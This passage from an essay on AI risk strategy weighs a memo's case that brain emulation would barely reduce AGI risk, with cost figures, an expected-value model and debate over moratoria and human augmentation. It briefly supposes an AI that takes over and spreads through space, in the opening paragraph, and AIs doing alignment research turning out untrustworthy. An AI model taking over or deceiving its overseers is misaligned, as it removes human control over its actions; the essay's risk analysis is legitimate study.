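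Bostrom judged these background risks to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, citing the absence of visible alien civilisations. Something seems to stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space, and it is probably not AI of the kind Bostrom feared, since an AI that took over and spread would be just as visible as its makers. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, some other danger may be more serious than it looks. The argument is speculative, because the obstacle may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. But it does show that waiting carries a risk that is hard to estimate.

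### The case that uploads would not matter

A memo posted online in 2026 asks whether emulation could reduce the risk from AGI, and concludes that it probably could not, mainly because of timing. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but thinks uploads are decades away unless AI helps develop them. Even with superintelligent help, the first upload would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because laboratories would need months to grow neurons and learn how their connections change, and more months to test the method on a mouse and then scan a person.

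The author also thinks uploads would be poor value as workers. Each upload would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, cost around $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. An hour of its thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same expert. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current AI model. With 1% of the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027, developers could run about 50 uploads, which at top speed would do the thinking of 250 people.

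These numbers greatly weaken the argument from speed. At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give at most 20 years of thought, not the 4,000 she had hoped for. The numbers matter less under a long halt, because uploads would not have to compete with stronger AI and chips might have become much cheaper.

The author calls the safety case weak for several other reasons:

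- **A small error could change the person.** Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter people's moods or memories by changing the brain's chemistry. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone on a drug that never wore off.
- **AI may be easier to trust.** Developers can see a good deal of what happens inside a language model, and will have spent much more effort on aligning and testing it than on any upload.
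- **Making an upload smarter is risky.** If small chemical changes can alter a personality, a large increase in intelligence could do much more. An AI whose makers control its design may be a better starting point.
- **There are cheaper ways to study human values.** Language models have learned a lot about them from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without killing them.

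The comparison with AI is the most debatable of these. An upload is also software, so its operators could inspect every simulated neuron, though they might not understand what they saw, as with language models. The reason to trust an upload is that it copies someone whose character people already knew, but the author doubts that this character would survive such unusual circumstances.

The memo also estimates the benefit of investing $100 million in emulation before AGI arrives. It considers only worlds with a global moratorium on AI, since the author thinks uploads would be irrelevant without one. The calculation has four parts:

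1. **Time saved.** The money makes uploads arrive about 0.3 months earlier.
2. **Whether this matters.** The extra time helps only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the uploads were ready. The author puts the chance of that at 0.3%.
3. **Whether the scenario happens.** There is a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics allows a moratorium. Together that is 1%.
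4. **How much is at stake.** In that scenario, having uploads in time lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 gives a risk reduction of three in a million, which the author considers too little for the money. But if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that reduction would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 per life. The investment therefore looks bad only compared with other ways of reducing the same risk.

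The 0.3% comes from a simple model in which the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing every month. If that monthly rate is *r*, uploads take *T* months to build and the money saves *m* months, the chance that those months are decisive is about

*rm* × e<sup>−*rT*</sup>

This is largest when *r* = 1/*T*, where it equals *m* / (e*T*). With *m* at 0.3 and *T* at 12, the maximum is 0.9%. The author lowered this to 0.3% because *r* is unlikely to be so close to 1/*T*.

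The 12-month estimate depends on a very capable AI doing much of the work. That fits route 4 better than route 2, where the halt would come before anyone had such an AI and uploads might take decades. If uploads took 20 years and the investment shortened that by one year, the largest possible value would only double, to 1.8%. The two 10% guesses matter more. Raising both to 50% would make the investment 25 times as valuable, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

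The replies did little to test the argument. One reader called it correct and important, but mostly worried that few people were reading it because the author had written it with AI help. The author then added a note saying that the ideas were their own but that Claude had written most of the appendices. Those appendices contain many of the detailed cost estimates, which the author describes as rough.

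### Keeping the option open

Society can pursue both paths at once. Developers could continue automated alignment research while a few laboratories work on augmentation and uploads, in case governments later agree on a long halt. If the AIs doing alignment research turned out to be untrustworthy, there would already be an alternative to develop during a halt.

The worked comparison supports this as long as the programmes are small. With only a 5% chance that the order holds, and the other numbers unchanged, an attempt is worthwhile if a broken order reduces the chance of success by less than about 1.2 percentage points. Moving most alignment researchers into neuroscience would probably reduce it by more than that, but funding a few laboratories staffed by people who would not otherwise work on AI might reduce it by much less.

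The memo's figures also favour a small programme. The memo estimates that $10 million would do about half as much good as $100 million, or about five times as much per dollar, and that $1 billion would do less than twice as much good as $100 million. The field is too small to absorb $1 billion quickly, because it takes years to train specialists and build laboratories.

The best projects to start early are those that neither money nor better AI could speed up later. One is following the development of children born after embryo selection, since collecting 20 years of data takes 20 years. Training specialists is another. Proofreading brain maps is a poor choice, because a more capable AI would probably do it for almost nothing.

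A small programme could still do harm by helping AI companies build AGI sooner. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, assuming that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that the money would add 7% to the relevant research. A pessimistic estimate is about four days for each year remaining until AGI. Critics of emulation worry more that a single discovery could reveal how the brain learns, a risk that isn't visible in an average. Augmentation avoids most of this problem, because geneticists can find variants associated with intelligence without learning how intelligence works.

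Some brain research might help the default path directly. In a debate about whether emulation research does net harm, one participant supported mapping brains to understand the innate drives behind compassion and other social feelings. Developers might then be able to give an AI similar drives. These drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten a year, so studying them all would take centuries at that rate. A full map would show which groups to study first. The participant argued that this would reveal little about how the brain learns, which is what AI companies could use to make stronger systems.

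His opponent replied that AI developers have long justified dangerous research by its benefits for safety, and that funders have been bad at judging when that justification holds. He thought mapping alone was less worrying than a project aimed at complete uploads. A funder who accepted both points could pay to map the brain regions that control drives, but not the cortex's learning mechanisms.

Research on augmentation would also be useful if people decided never to build superintelligent AI. Another participant in the discussion of automated alignment suggested that humanity could keep making itself more intelligent, slowly and deliberately, for as long as it liked. There would then be no second transition to an AI. People would still have to judge at each step whether their more intelligent successors were keeping what they valued.
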